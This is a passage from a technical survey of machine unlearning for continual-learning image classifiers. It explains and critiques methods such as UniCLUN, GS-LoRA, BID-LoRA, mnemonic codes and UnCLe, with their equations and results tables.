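| Gradient ascent | 17.1% |
| Tilted target | 83.6% |

The tilted target is their own method. It removes the deleted class from the original model's output and then shifts probability towards similar classes:

$$q_c \propto p_c\, e^{\beta s_c} \quad (c \neq y),$$

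where $s_c$ is the similarity of class $c$ to the deleted class and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. In the earlier example, simple rescaling gives 0.80 to "bus" and 0.20 to "car". If "bus" has a similarity of 1, "car" has 0, and $\beta = 1$, tilting changes this to 0.92 and 0.08.

Another way to approach the retrained reference model is to use a better-trained teacher. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher on a support set of examples until it reaches a chosen accuracy. Higher thresholds brought the teacher's accuracy on the deleted data closer to that of the retrained model. The final student changed little across thresholds from 30% to 99%, so moderate training was enough.

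### UniCLUN

*A Unified Framework for Continual Learning and Machine Unlearning* (Chatterjee, Chundawat and colleagues, 2024) brought the bad teacher into continual learning. Its method, UniCLUN, trains a student directly by gradient descent and updates a good teacher to slowly follow the student. The good teacher is the model that is deployed.

Both networks consist of a feature extractor, an output layer and a projector, which turns features into vectors for comparing images (embeddings). For a request to learn, the loss has four terms:

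$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{od}} + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}} + \alpha_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{scd}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is cross-entropy on the new images and the replay buffer.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}$ is the average of $\omega(x)\,\|z_T(x)-z_S(x)\|^2$ over the buffer, where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the logits of teacher and student. The weight $\omega(x)$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class, so the student pays little attention to images that the teacher gets wrong.
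- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}}$ draws each student embedding towards the teacher's embeddings of the same class, relative to those of other classes.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{scd}}$ does the same among the student's own embeddings.

The last two are contrastive losses. For an embedding $a$ and a partner $b$ of the same class, each adds

$$-\log \frac{h(a,b)}{\sum_k h(a,k)}, \qquad h(a,b) = e^{(\cos(a,b)-1)/\tau},$$

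where $\cos(a,b)$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $k$ runs over the available embeddings and $\tau$ is a temperature. The published formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}}$ lacks the minus sign; minimising it as printed would push matching embeddings apart.

To delete a class, UniCLUN first removes it from the buffer. It then trains the student on the two-teacher loss of Chundawat and colleagues, here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CU}}$, with the good teacher as $T$ and buffer images as the retained data.

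A flag on the request selects $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ or $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CU}}$. UniCLUN therefore never learns and deletes in the same step, because either $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_L$ in the general objective is always zero. For retention during deletion, the paper's equations use the KL term, but its pseudocode instead applies $\mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cd}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{scd}}$ to the buffer.

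After each student update, the good teacher's weights change by a random momentum rule:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow m\,\theta_T + (1-m)\big[(1-X)\,\theta_T + X\,\theta_S\big],$$

where $X$ is 1 with probability $P$ and 0 otherwise. If $X=0$, nothing happens. If $X=1$, the teacher closes a fraction $1-m$ of its distance from the student. For instance, with $m=0.99$, $P=0.2$ and a student that no longer changes, about 37% of the distance remains on average after 500 steps. With $P=0.8$, only 2% remains. The model in use can thus still recognise a class that the student has already lost.

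Unlike the method of Vahedifar and colleagues, UniCLUN does not mask the deleted class in the good teacher's output, so its retention term can work against its deletion term.

### Results with different buffer sizes

Chatterjee and colleagues tested UniCLUN on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In the hardest sequence, each class was a separate task. The model learned classes 0 to 4, deleted classes 1, 3 and 4 one after another, then learned classes 5 to 9.

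| Accuracy | Buffer of 200 | Buffer of 500 | Buffer of 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 4 just before its deletion | 82.2% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Class 4 right after its deletion | 34.5% | 62.6% | 71.0% |
| Class 4 after learning class 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the seven live classes at the end | 49.7% | 62.8% | 85.8% |

Larger buffers protected the retained classes much better, but also left more of class 4 in the model. The slow teacher, the missing mask, or an untrained teacher that happened to prefer class 4 could each explain why so much remained, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

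Learning class 5 completed the deletion because neither the new data nor the buffer contained any images of class 4. Vahedifar and colleagues describe this as a useful side of catastrophic forgetting, but warn that it is not guaranteed. Until it learns another class, the model in use still recognises one it was supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on a deleted class can even rise. With the largest buffer, accuracy on class 3 was 34.6% after that class was deleted and 47.2% after class 4 was deleted.

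The runs with 200 and 500 images used the same settings, so the rise from 34.5% to 62.6% shows the effect of buffer size more clearly. For the run with 5,120 images, Chatterjee and colleagues also raised the weight on replay from 0.5 to 1.0, which favours retention, and $P$ from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes the good teacher follow the student faster. This largest buffer holds about a tenth as many images as CIFAR-10's training set.

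In another test, with five classes per task, average accuracy on the deleted classes after deletion was 0% with a buffer of 200 images, 29% with 500 and 19% with 5,120. So a larger buffer doesn't always make deletion worse. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't support the trade-off either, because it models the effectiveness of deletion as $1-\beta/N$ for a buffer of $N$ images, and this expression rises as $N$ grows instead of falling as claimed.

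### Why deletion can raise accuracy on other classes

Chatterjee and colleagues also ran a sequence with two classes per task. The model learned classes 0 to 7, deleted 2, 3, 6 and 7, and then learned 8 and 9. Classes 0, 1, 4 and 5 stayed throughout, and their average accuracy changed as follows:

| Buffer | After learning eight classes | After deleting four | After learning two more |
|---|---|---|---|
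| 200 | 67% | 88% | 56% |
| 500 | 81% | 94% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 92% | 98% | 92% |

Deletion raised accuracy partly by removing classes that the model had wrongly chosen. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a bus probabilities of 0.45 for "truck", 0.40 for "bus" and 0.15 for "car", so it answers "truck". Without "truck", the probabilities become 0.73 for "bus" and 0.27 for "car", and the model answers correctly, although it has learned nothing more about buses. If the other logits stay the same, removing a class can never turn a correct answer on an image from a retained class into a wrong one.

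This probably does not account for the whole rise. With a buffer of 200, deleting only classes 2 and 3 raised accuracy on class 4 from 53% to 94%. Before that deletion, the model correctly classified only 35% of class 2 images and 27% of class 3 images, so it is unlikely to have given those labels to about 40% of class 4 images. Continual learners tend to favour the classes they learned last, here 6 and 7, and replaying the retained classes during deletion may have corrected that bias. Accuracy on class 7 fell from 98% to 91% at the same step, which is consistent with this explanation. A run with the same replay but no deletion would show whether replay alone raises accuracy on class 4.

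The number of competing classes also distorts one of the paper's comparisons. The paper reports that, with a buffer of 200, accuracy on retained classes rose from 65.7% before unlearning to 70.35% afterwards. But the first figure averages accuracy over all eight classes learned by then, including the four about to be deleted. The second averages accuracy over the six classes that remained at the end, including two newly learned ones that were recognised almost perfectly.

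Comparing UniCLUN with retraining is fairer because both models then have the same six classes. UniCLUN's average accuracy was 7 points below retraining with a buffer of 200 images, 3 points below with 500 and 1 point below with 5,120. Most of the loss was on the oldest classes. With the 200-image buffer, accuracy on class 0 was 20%, compared with 45% after retraining. Later work often uses UniCLUN as a baseline. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, it deletes classes fully but retains less of the others than their method does.

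### Compact and scattered features

A few months before UniCLUN, Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Learning and Selective Forgetting via Contrastive Strategy*, proposed a joint loss that acts on features instead of outputs. For each class $c$, the method keeps a prototype $\mu_c$, the running average of the features of that class. It pulls the features $f_i$ of a retained or new class towards the prototype and pushes those of a deleted class away from it:

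$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{compact}} = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \|f_i-\mu_c\|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scatter}} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{c\ \text{deleted}}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \frac{1}{\|f_i-\mu_c\|}.$$

Here $N_p$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of kept and deleted classes in the batch. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the scattering loss cannot fall below zero. Its push on a feature at distance $d$ from the prototype is $1/d^2$, so the push at a distance of 10 is a hundredth of the push at a distance of 1. The method also applies this loss to two compressed versions of the features, with half and a quarter of the dimensions.

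The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} + \lambda_p(\mathcal{L}_{\text{compact}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}) + \lambda_d(\mathcal{L}_{\text{scatter}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}).$$

Cross-entropy trains the model on the new classes, and distillation applies only to the retained ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$ keeps the running prototypes close to those of the current batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}$ pushes prototypes of different classes apart. The background term applies only to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It moves deleted objects towards the "background" class so that the model doesn't label them as retained classes. For classification, the method gets its information about old classes from Shibata and colleagues' mnemonic codes and needs no original images.

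Shan and colleagues compared the method with LwF limited to the retained classes, and with those codes combined with distillation and EWC. The tests were task-incremental. Each cell gives the accuracy on the retained classes, then the drop in accuracy on the deleted ones.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF on retained classes | 81.3% / 58.8 | 68.3% / 33.1 | 88.2% / 38.6 |
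| Mnemonic codes | 75.3% / 84.4 | 66.0% / 57.4 | 86.0% / 64.5 |
| Compact and scattered features | 78.2% / 85.6 | 67.4% / 61.0 | 87.2% / 67.1 |

The new losses improved modestly on mnemonic codes, by one to four points on both measures, but the results include no estimate of variation between runs. LwF retained slightly more but deleted far less, because leaving a class out of its protection against forgetting only allows the class to be forgotten gradually.

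A segmentation experiment shows what each loss term contributes. The model first learned fifteen object classes, then learned five more while deleting five of the original fifteen.

| Terms added to cross-entropy and distillation | Retained classes | Fall on deleted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype consistency only | 67.1 | 61.0 |
| + compact and separate | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| + scatter | 47.4 | 80.1 |
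| + compact, separate and scatter | 64.3 | 79.4 |
| + all of these and background | 67.1 | 80.0 |

Scattering alone deleted well but lowered the retained classes' scores by almost 20 points. Adding the terms that compact and separate the retained classes recovered most of that loss and barely weakened deletion. Without scattering, however, those two terms made deletion worse. Changing the ratio of $\lambda_p$ to $\lambda_d$ had the expected effects, and equal weights gave the best balance.

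Accuracy on the deleted classes fell from 89.3% to 15.2% in five epochs (passes through the data), while methods that only stopped protecting those classes took much longer. Accuracy fell by 88.7 points when one class was deleted and by 56.0 points when ten were.

The retrain reference has learned from the other classes and, as the automobile example shows, treats an unseen class in a regular way. The argument for scattering relies instead on an untrained network, which gives irregular features to images of the same class. Shan and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not compare their model with a retrained one, so their results do not show how far scattered features differ from those of the reference.

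Later methods also shape features but move them to different targets. Rachapudi and colleagues map all deleted images to a single "escape point" far from the centres of the retained classes. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) combines a deletion loss with a term that anchors retained images to their class prototypes, and limits both to a small low-rank change in the weights.

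## How is it done on a pretrained model with small added matrices?

Most of the methods described so far can change any weight in the network. In a large pretrained model, this means every request takes a lot of computation and may change weights that the retained classes need. Several newer methods freeze the pretrained weights and train small added matrices, called adapters. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

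A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA adds a second path next to it:

$$u = Wx + BAx,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before.

One feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so $W$ has 2,359,296 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 24,576 weights and $A$ has 6,144, for a total of 30,720, or 1.3% of the layer. However, the update depends on only eight directions of the input. If an input is at right angles to all eight rows of $A$, then $Ax$ is zero and the update doesn't change the layer's output. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard the adapter, so the model is no larger or slower than the original.

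### How GS-LoRA chooses what to alter

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, applied adapters to sequences of requests that only delete classes. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the image, and a small feed-forward network. For each request, their method, GS-LoRA ("group sparse LoRA"), puts new adapters into the feed-forward network of every block, trains them and merges them into the weights. The classifier's output layer stays frozen, so the deletion has to happen in the layers below it. The loss is

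$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(D_r) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; b - \ell(D_f)\big) + \alpha \sum_{l} \big(\|B_l\|_F + \|A_l\|_F\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on a small buffer of retained images. The second is gradient ascent on the deleted data, which stops once the loss there reaches the bound $b$. In the face-recognition experiments $b$ was 110, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-48}$ for the correct person. An even guess among 100 people gives a loss of only 4.6, so the bound still lets training push that probability far below what a model that had never seen the person would assign.

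The third term determines which blocks change. $\|B_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $B_l$, and the matrices in block $l$ form one group. The gradient of this norm has length 1 however small the matrix is. The matrix therefore shrinks to zero, and the block keeps its pretrained weights, unless the other two terms produce an opposing gradient of length at least $\alpha$. A penalty on the squared norm would make every block's change smaller without removing any of them, because its gradient has length 2 when the norm is 1 but only 0.02 when the norm is 0.01.

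The same constant force can prevent deletion altogether. With $\alpha = 0.01$ from the start, every adapter stayed at zero, and accuracy on the ten people's faces meant to be deleted remained at 73.8%. Zhao and colleagues therefore train for 20 epochs without the penalty and then switch it on for the other 80. Accuracy on the deleted faces fell to 2.0% with one of the six blocks unchanged, and with $\alpha = 0.02$ it fell to 0.7% with three blocks unchanged.

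Leaving more blocks unchanged did not improve accuracy on the retained classes in that test. It was 71.1% with one unchanged block and 70.0% with three. The penalty is more useful for retained classes that have no images in the buffer. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced the damage to those classes.

In *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to classes that should be kept but have no images in the buffer. They made four requests, each deleting 20 of the original 100 people, and left five of the people to be kept out of the buffer. After the first request, accuracy on those five had fallen from 70.9% to 63.1% with GS-LoRA, compared with 50.6% for the distillation method LwF and 9.6% for DER++, both of which retrained almost the whole network. GS-LoRA's small adapters slowed the damage to these unprotected classes,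 but its accuracy on them was still down to 12.5% after the fourth request.

Three successors of GS-LoRA keep the adapters and change how training uses them:

- GS-LoRA++, from the same 2025 paper, records each class's average logits before the deletion. It then moves deleted images away from their class average and keeps retained images close to theirs. With only four training images per person, deleting ten people left 3.9% accuracy on them, compared with 14.5% for GS-LoRA.
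- Feng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *FG-OrIU*, find the main directions of the deleted and the retained features in every layer. Training pushes the deleted images' features out of their old directions and removes the part of each gradient that would disturb the retained ones. After four deletions, retained accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 75.4% for GS-LoRA++.
- Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models*, first pick out the layers and weight directions that respond most to the deleted classes, and build the adapters from those. Over four requests, the method averaged 75.0% on retained faces and 0.1% on deleted ones, compared with 71.6% and 3.1% for GS-LoRA.

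Two of these gains may be smaller than they look. The 80.5% in FG-OrIU is six points above the pretrained model's accuracy on the same people, but by then only 20 of the 100 people were left, and removing possible wrong answers can raise accuracy on its own, as it did with UniCLUN. In the third comparison, GS-LoRA's figures match those of the 2024 paper. When its developers reran it for the 2025 paper, it left at most 0.1% accuracy on the people it had just deleted, so most of that gap in deletion probably comes from the settings.

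### Learning first or deleting first

Xing, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning*, used the same kind of adapter for requests to delete some classes and learn others. Their task, "knowledge swapping", starts with a pretrained model, some of its old classes to retain, others to delete, and new classes to learn, which may come from a quite different dataset. They split the work into a learning phase and a deletion phase and asked which should come first. One reason to delete first is that it might free capacity for the new classes.

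The learning phase minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(D_r) + \beta\,\ell(D_{\text{new}}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

and the deletion phase minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(D_r) + \ell(D_{\text{new}}) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; b - \ell(D_f)\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

The deletion term is GS-LoRA's bounded gradient ascent. Xing and colleagues also describe $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ as a group-sparsity penalty, but their formula squares the norms. As printed, it only shrinks the adapters and doesn't set any to zero.

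In the first experiments, a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes had to delete five of them and learn five species of bird. Deletion cut accuracy on the five old classes from 84.4% to 0.4%, but learning the birds afterwards brought it back to 80.8%. A model that learned the birds without deleting anything scored 82.4% on the same classes, so the later learning had almost completely undone the deletion, even though it used no images of the deleted classes. When the model learned the birds first and then deleted the old classes, accuracy on the deleted classes ended at 0%. Accuracy on the other classes was slightly lower, at 91.7% instead of 94.0% on the birds and 86.4% instead of 86.9% on the retained classes. The pattern was the same when the new classes were satellite scenes, pets or diseased plant leaves, and when the numbers of deleted and new classes rose to ten.

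Xing and colleagues tested longer sequences on segmentation. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the predicted and true regions overlap, with five deleted classes and five new ones from the Pascal VOC dataset.

| Phases | Retained | New | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Delete | 50.4 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Delete, learn | 50.7 | 85.5 | 49.4 |
| Delete, learn, delete | 51.0 | 88.1 | 0.2 |
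| Learn | 50.2 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| Learn, delete | 50.6 | 85.4 | 0.1 |
| Learn, delete, learn | 50.5 | 95.8 | 45.5 |

They attribute the difference to where the changes happen. Measuring the weights layer by layer, they found that learning new classes mostly altered the early layers, which detect simple features, while deletion mostly altered the late layers, which represent whole objects. If deletion comes first, the late layers learn to suppress a class based on the inputs they receive from the early layers. Learning new classes then changes those inputs, and the suppression no longer works. If learning comes first, the early layers have already settled when deletion starts.

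The measurements fit this account, but the experiments don't test it. Freezing the early layers during the learning phase would show whether their changes cause the relapse. The table also suggests a simpler rule, that deletion holds if it comes last. The sequence "learn, delete, learn" starts in the recommended order but still ends with a score of 45.5 on the deleted classes.

The two losses make this outcome more likely. The deletion loss has a term that protects the newly learned classes, but the learning loss has no term that keeps the deleted classes out. The comparison therefore confounds the order of the phases with whether the last phase includes a deletion term. A run that kept the deletion term during learning would separate the two effects.

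The regularisation may also contribute. The paper's equations always add the adapter to the original pretrained weights, which still recognise the deleted classes. If one adapter serves both phases, shrinking it during the learning phase moves the model back towards those weights. An EWC penalty with an old anchor has the same problem. This would explain how accuracy came so close to that of a model that had never deleted anything. Merging the adapter into the weights before the learning phase would prevent this.

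The effect also varies in size. In object detection, deletion lowered the score on five classes from 44.5 to 3.4, and later learning raised it only to 7.7 with birds and 11.1 with dogs. With some other methods, such as UniCLUN and the pairing of LwF with SalUn, learning after a deletion lowered accuracy on the deleted class further. The order of the phases clearly matters for this method, but the results don't establish that the same is true of neural networks in general.

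Learning before deleting is a sensible precaution for a single request. In a sequence of requests, however, the next request's learning phase always follows the last request's deletion phase. Repeating the old deletions after each learning phase would require the deleted images, which the operator should no longer have after an erasure request.

### BID-LoRA: three adapters and an escape point

BID-LoRA ("bi-directional LoRA"), the method of Rachapudi and colleagues, avoids the choice between the two orders by retaining, deleting and learning in every training step. Its designers suspected that a single adapter deteriorates over many requests because it has to serve three conflicting aims. They therefore gave each attention layer three adapters, one for retained classes, one for new classes and one for deleted classes:

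$$u = Wx + s\,\big(B_rA_r + B_nA_n + B_fA_f\big)\,x.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The adapters for retained and new classes have rank 8, and the deletion adapter has rank 4. About 5% of the model's weights are trainable.

Before training, the method chooses a point in feature space to which it will send all images of the deleted classes. It computes the average features $c_i$ of each retained class $i$, and then looks for the direction

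$$d^* = \arg\min_{\|d\|=1}\; \max_i\; d\cdot c_i.$$

For any direction $d$, the inner maximum is reached at the retained class that lies furthest along $d$. The outer minimum gives $d^*$, the direction in which this furthest class is as far back as possible. The escape point is $t = \lambda d^*$, where $\lambda$ sets its distance from the origin.

Suppose features have two dimensions, with "bus" centred on $(1, 0)$ and "car" on $(0, 1)$. The direction $(-1, 0)$ points directly away from "bus" but is at right angles to "car", so the larger of its two dot products is 0. The direction $(-0.71, -0.71)$ has a dot product of $-0.71$ with both, and no other direction makes the larger dot product lower. With $\lambda = 10$, the escape point is $(-7.1, -7.1)$.

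The formula does not account for where the deleted classes are. If "truck" were centred near $(-0.7, -0.7)$, training would push trucks further in that direction, and the output row for "truck" would probably give them an even higher logit. Rachapudi and colleagues measured very low accuracies on deleted classes, which suggests that this is rare in a real, high-dimensional feature space, but the method has no safeguard against it.

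Each of the three adapters has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \|h(x_f)-t\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lambda_1\,\ell(x_r) + \lambda_2\,\|h(x_r)-h_T(x_r)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_n = \ell(x_n).$$

The deletion loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ pulls the features of every deleted image toward the escape point. The retention loss combines cross-entropy on the buffer with a term that keeps the features close to $h_T$, the features the model produced before the request. The loss for new classes is ordinary cross-entropy.

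One training step then has three parts:

1. A batch of retained images updates the retention adapter and the classifier's rows for the retained classes.
2. A batch of deleted images updates the deletion adapter. The algorithm also lists the rows for the deleted classes here, but $\mathcal{L}_f$ depends only on the features, so it gives those rows no gradient.
3. A batch of new images updates the adapter for new classes and their rows in the classifier.

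During each part, the other two adapters and all other rows stay frozen. After the last epoch, the method merges all three adapters into $W$.

The paper gives two inconsistent formulas for this merge, and one is presumably a misprint. Its equation adds the deletion adapter, as above, but its algorithm subtracts it: $W \leftarrow W + s\,(B_rA_r + B_nA_n - B_fA_f)$. The sign has to be the same in training and merging. For example, if a feature that identifies trucks has the value 1.0 and the deletion adapter learns to contribute $-0.9$, adding the adapter reduces the feature to 0.1, while subtracting it strengthens the feature to 1.9.

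### Tests of BID-LoRA's parts

Rachapudi and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time, starting with the rank. The number of training epochs differs between these tests, so figures can't be compared across them.

| Rank | Trainable weights | Deleted | Retained | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 48.6% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 41.9% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 0.8% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
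| 16 | 8.6% | 1.1% | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| 64 | 25.0% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 79.1% |

Rank 1 was enough for deletion, which makes sense if all deleted images only have to move towards one point. Retaining old classes and learning new ones needed a much higher rank. Rachapudi and colleagues say that performance levels off beyond rank 8, but accuracy on the new classes was still almost ten points higher at rank 64 than at rank 8.

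The next test varied the distance of the escape point from the origin, which $\lambda$ controls. Accuracy on the deleted classes was 8.8% with $\lambda = 0$, where the escape point is the origin and has no direction. It was 4.1% with $\lambda = 2$, 4.3% with $\lambda = 5$ and 0.5% with $\lambda = 10$. Drawing all deleted images to one place therefore accounts for most of the deletion, and distance for the rest. The test did not include a random direction at the same distance, so nobody has shown that the chosen direction matters.

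Reducing the buffer from all the retained data to 10% of it lowered retained accuracy from 68% to 65%. Accuracy on the new classes was 82% with all the data, 71% with half, 79% with 30% and 80% with 10%. These irregular results suggest that single runs vary by several points, so the small loss from using the smaller buffer is encouraging but uncertain.

The comparison with a single adapter matters most because separate adapters are the method's main idea. Ordinary LoRA reached 74.3% accuracy on retained classes, 85.1% on new ones and 0.0% on deleted ones, while BID-LoRA reached 77.1%, 85.9% and 0.1%. But BID-LoRA had twice as many trainable weights, and the rank test shows how much extra weights can help. All the retained accuracies in these two tests are multiples of 1/140, which suggests a test set of 140 images. If so, BID-LoRA's three-point advantage on retained classes is a difference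 of four images. Comparing it with a single adapter of the same total size over several requests would better test whether separate adapters prevent gradual decline.

### Erasure before and after the merge

In the last test, Rachapudi and colleagues trained all three adapters and then switched them off one at a time. They restored the original classifier so any differences would come from the adapters.

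| Adapters in use | Deleted | Retained | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 73.6% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 84.1% | 56.8% |
| All except deletion | 70.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| All except retention | 0.0% | 0.2% | 64.6% |
| All except new classes | 0.0% | 84.1% | 0.0% |

The paper presents the table as proof that each adapter specialises in its own job, but the fourth row shows that the adapters also interfere with one another. The pretrained model recognised 82% of the retained images with no adapter. With the deletion adapter and the adapter for new classes switched on, it recognised almost none of them until the retention adapter repaired the damage. The table doesn't show which of those two adapters caused the drop. Restricting each gradient to one adapter keeps one loss from overwriting the weights trained by another, but every image still passes through all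 three adapters.

The third row matters more for deletion. Without the deletion adapter, accuracy on the deleted classes returned to 70.45%, only three points below its value before the deletion request. The frozen weights still held almost all the information about those classes, and the adapter only kept it from reaching the output. As long as the adapters are stored as separate files, anyone who has the model can bring the deleted classes back by leaving out the deletion adapter's file, without any training or images.

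Merging removes this switch, because the model then has one matrix per layer and no separate deletion adapter. But anyone who kept the adapters or the old weights can easily reverse the merge by subtraction. To honour an erasure request, an operator would therefore have to destroy both, including backups, which is impossible if the pretrained model is public.

The merge doesn't erase anything by itself either. Apart from rounding, the merged model computes the same features and outputs as the model with its adapters attached, so an attack that uses only those will work equally well on both. The three adapters together have a rank of at most 20, and the layers of DeiT-Tiny, the small transformer used in the rank test, take inputs of 192 numbers. Each adapted layer therefore still responds exactly as the old matrix did to at least 172 independent directions of its input. The switch-off test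 gives no evidence that the deleted classes are gone, though this doesn't prove that they can be recovered from the merged weights.

A better test is to freeze the merged network and train a new output layer on images of all classes. When Zhao and colleagues did this with GS-LoRA, accuracy on the deleted faces recovered to about 17%, compared with 70% after masking only the output rows. A merged adapter can therefore remove much more than an output mask. Rachapudi and colleagues did not run this test on BID-LoRA.

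## What can stand in for stored images of old classes?

BID-LoRA, like most of the methods so far, needs images of the retained classes at every request, but a continual learner often has none left. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* defines the problem so that, once a new task begins, the learner may keep neither old images nor a generative model that could produce similar ones.

Privacy law can be another obstacle. European and Californian laws restrict the storage of sensitive data, though they don't ban it outright. Rachapudi and colleagues write that these laws prohibit storing the full retained set if the data are sensitive, so they keep a tenth of it. But such a ban would also make it illegal to keep a tenth of people's photographs. A smaller buffer saves memory and time, but it doesn't solve the legal problem.

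One method stores a random pattern for each class instead of images, another stores a short list of numbers for each task, and a third stores a statistical description of each class's features.

### Mnemonic codes

Shibata and colleagues give every class $c$ a mnemonic code $\xi_c$, a grid of random colours the size of a training image. While the model learns the class, they blend the code into each picture $x$:

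$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\xi_c,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the result is almost an ordinary photograph of a bus, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is almost pure pattern. The network has to answer "bus" either way, which draws the features of buses towards those of the pattern. After training, the learner discards the photographs and keeps the codes.

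The loss for the next task has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(x_{\text{new}}) + \ell(\tilde{x}_{\text{new}}) + \gamma \sum_{c\ \text{retained}} \ell(\xi_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a version of cross-entropy in which the correct class must outscore the others by a margin. The first two terms train on the new images, plain and blended. The third trains the network to keep recognising the bare codes of retained classes, and the last combines distillation and EWC, both limited to those classes. There is no deletion term, so to delete a class, the operator leaves out its code and the network gradually forgets the class during later training.

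The codes have to be there from the first training run because a random pattern has no connection with buses until training creates one. Shibata and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, split into two tasks of fifty classes:

| Version | Retained classes | Fall on deleted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and EWC, no codes | 77.1% | 41.0 |
| Codes in later training, but never blended into images | 56.7% | 79.4 |
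| Full method | 74.9% | 73.1 |
| Full method, with the class's average image as its code | 73.2% | 76.7 |

Using codes the network had not already learned preserved old classes less well than using no codes at all. Training the network to label an arbitrary pattern as a bus changes the shared weights without protecting its response to real buses. A model already in use would therefore have to be retrained on its original images before the method could be applied to it.

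The table also shows that the codes mainly help deletion. Retained accuracy was slightly higher without them, and about six points higher when the same classes came in five or ten tasks. One likely reason the codes help deletion is that cross-entropy on a retained code lowers the logits of the deleted classes in the same output layer, whereas the restricted distillation excludes those logits. No test used the codes without distillation and EWC, so it is unclear how much the codes alone can preserve.

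Because the codes are random, they reveal nothing about the photographs, unlike average images. They also worked about as well. But discarding a code doesn't change the network's weights, which still hold the trace of the deleted class, so the model recognises that class as well as before until the next round of training. If an erasure request arrives when there is nothing new to learn, the operator would have to train on the remaining codes alone, which Shibata and colleagues did not try.

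### UnCLe: generated weights instead of old images

Adhikari and colleagues compare old and new weights instead of old and new outputs. In their method, UnCLe, a hypernetwork $H$ with weights $\phi$ generates a complete classifier for each task from a task embedding $e_t$, a learned list of 32 numbers. For an image from task 3, the hypernetwork generates a classifier from $e_3$, and that classifier labels the image.

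The loss for learning task $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(D_t;\, H(e_t;\phi)\big) + \frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{t'<t}\big\|H(e_{t'};\phi^*) - H(e_{t'};\phi)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi^*$ is a frozen copy of the hypernetwork's weights from before the request. The second term penalises any change in the classifiers generated for earlier tasks. It needs only their embeddings and the frozen copy.

Deleting task $f$ uses the same penalty for the retained tasks, plus a term that pulls the deleted task's generated weights towards noise:

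$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|H(e_f;\phi) - z_i\big\|^2.$$

The $z_i$ are $n = 10$ samples of Gaussian noise, redrawn at each step for at most 100 steps. The method also doesn't need images of the deleted task.

On average, the noise term shrinks the generated weights towards zero, although Adhikari and colleagues describe the result as similar to a randomly initialised network. The term's gradient is $2(\theta - \bar{z})$, where $\theta$ is the generated weights and $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the samples, and it averages to $2\theta$ over many draws. A classifier with zero weights gives every class the same probability. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the deleted tasks was 10.00% in every run, while that of retrained models varied by about a point around 9.7%. Giving every class exactly the same probability could reveal that a deletion took place.

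They also tried other ways to delete a task. The table gives accuracy on retained and deleted tasks for CIFAR-100 and for a sequence of five data sets, including digits, letters and clothing. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

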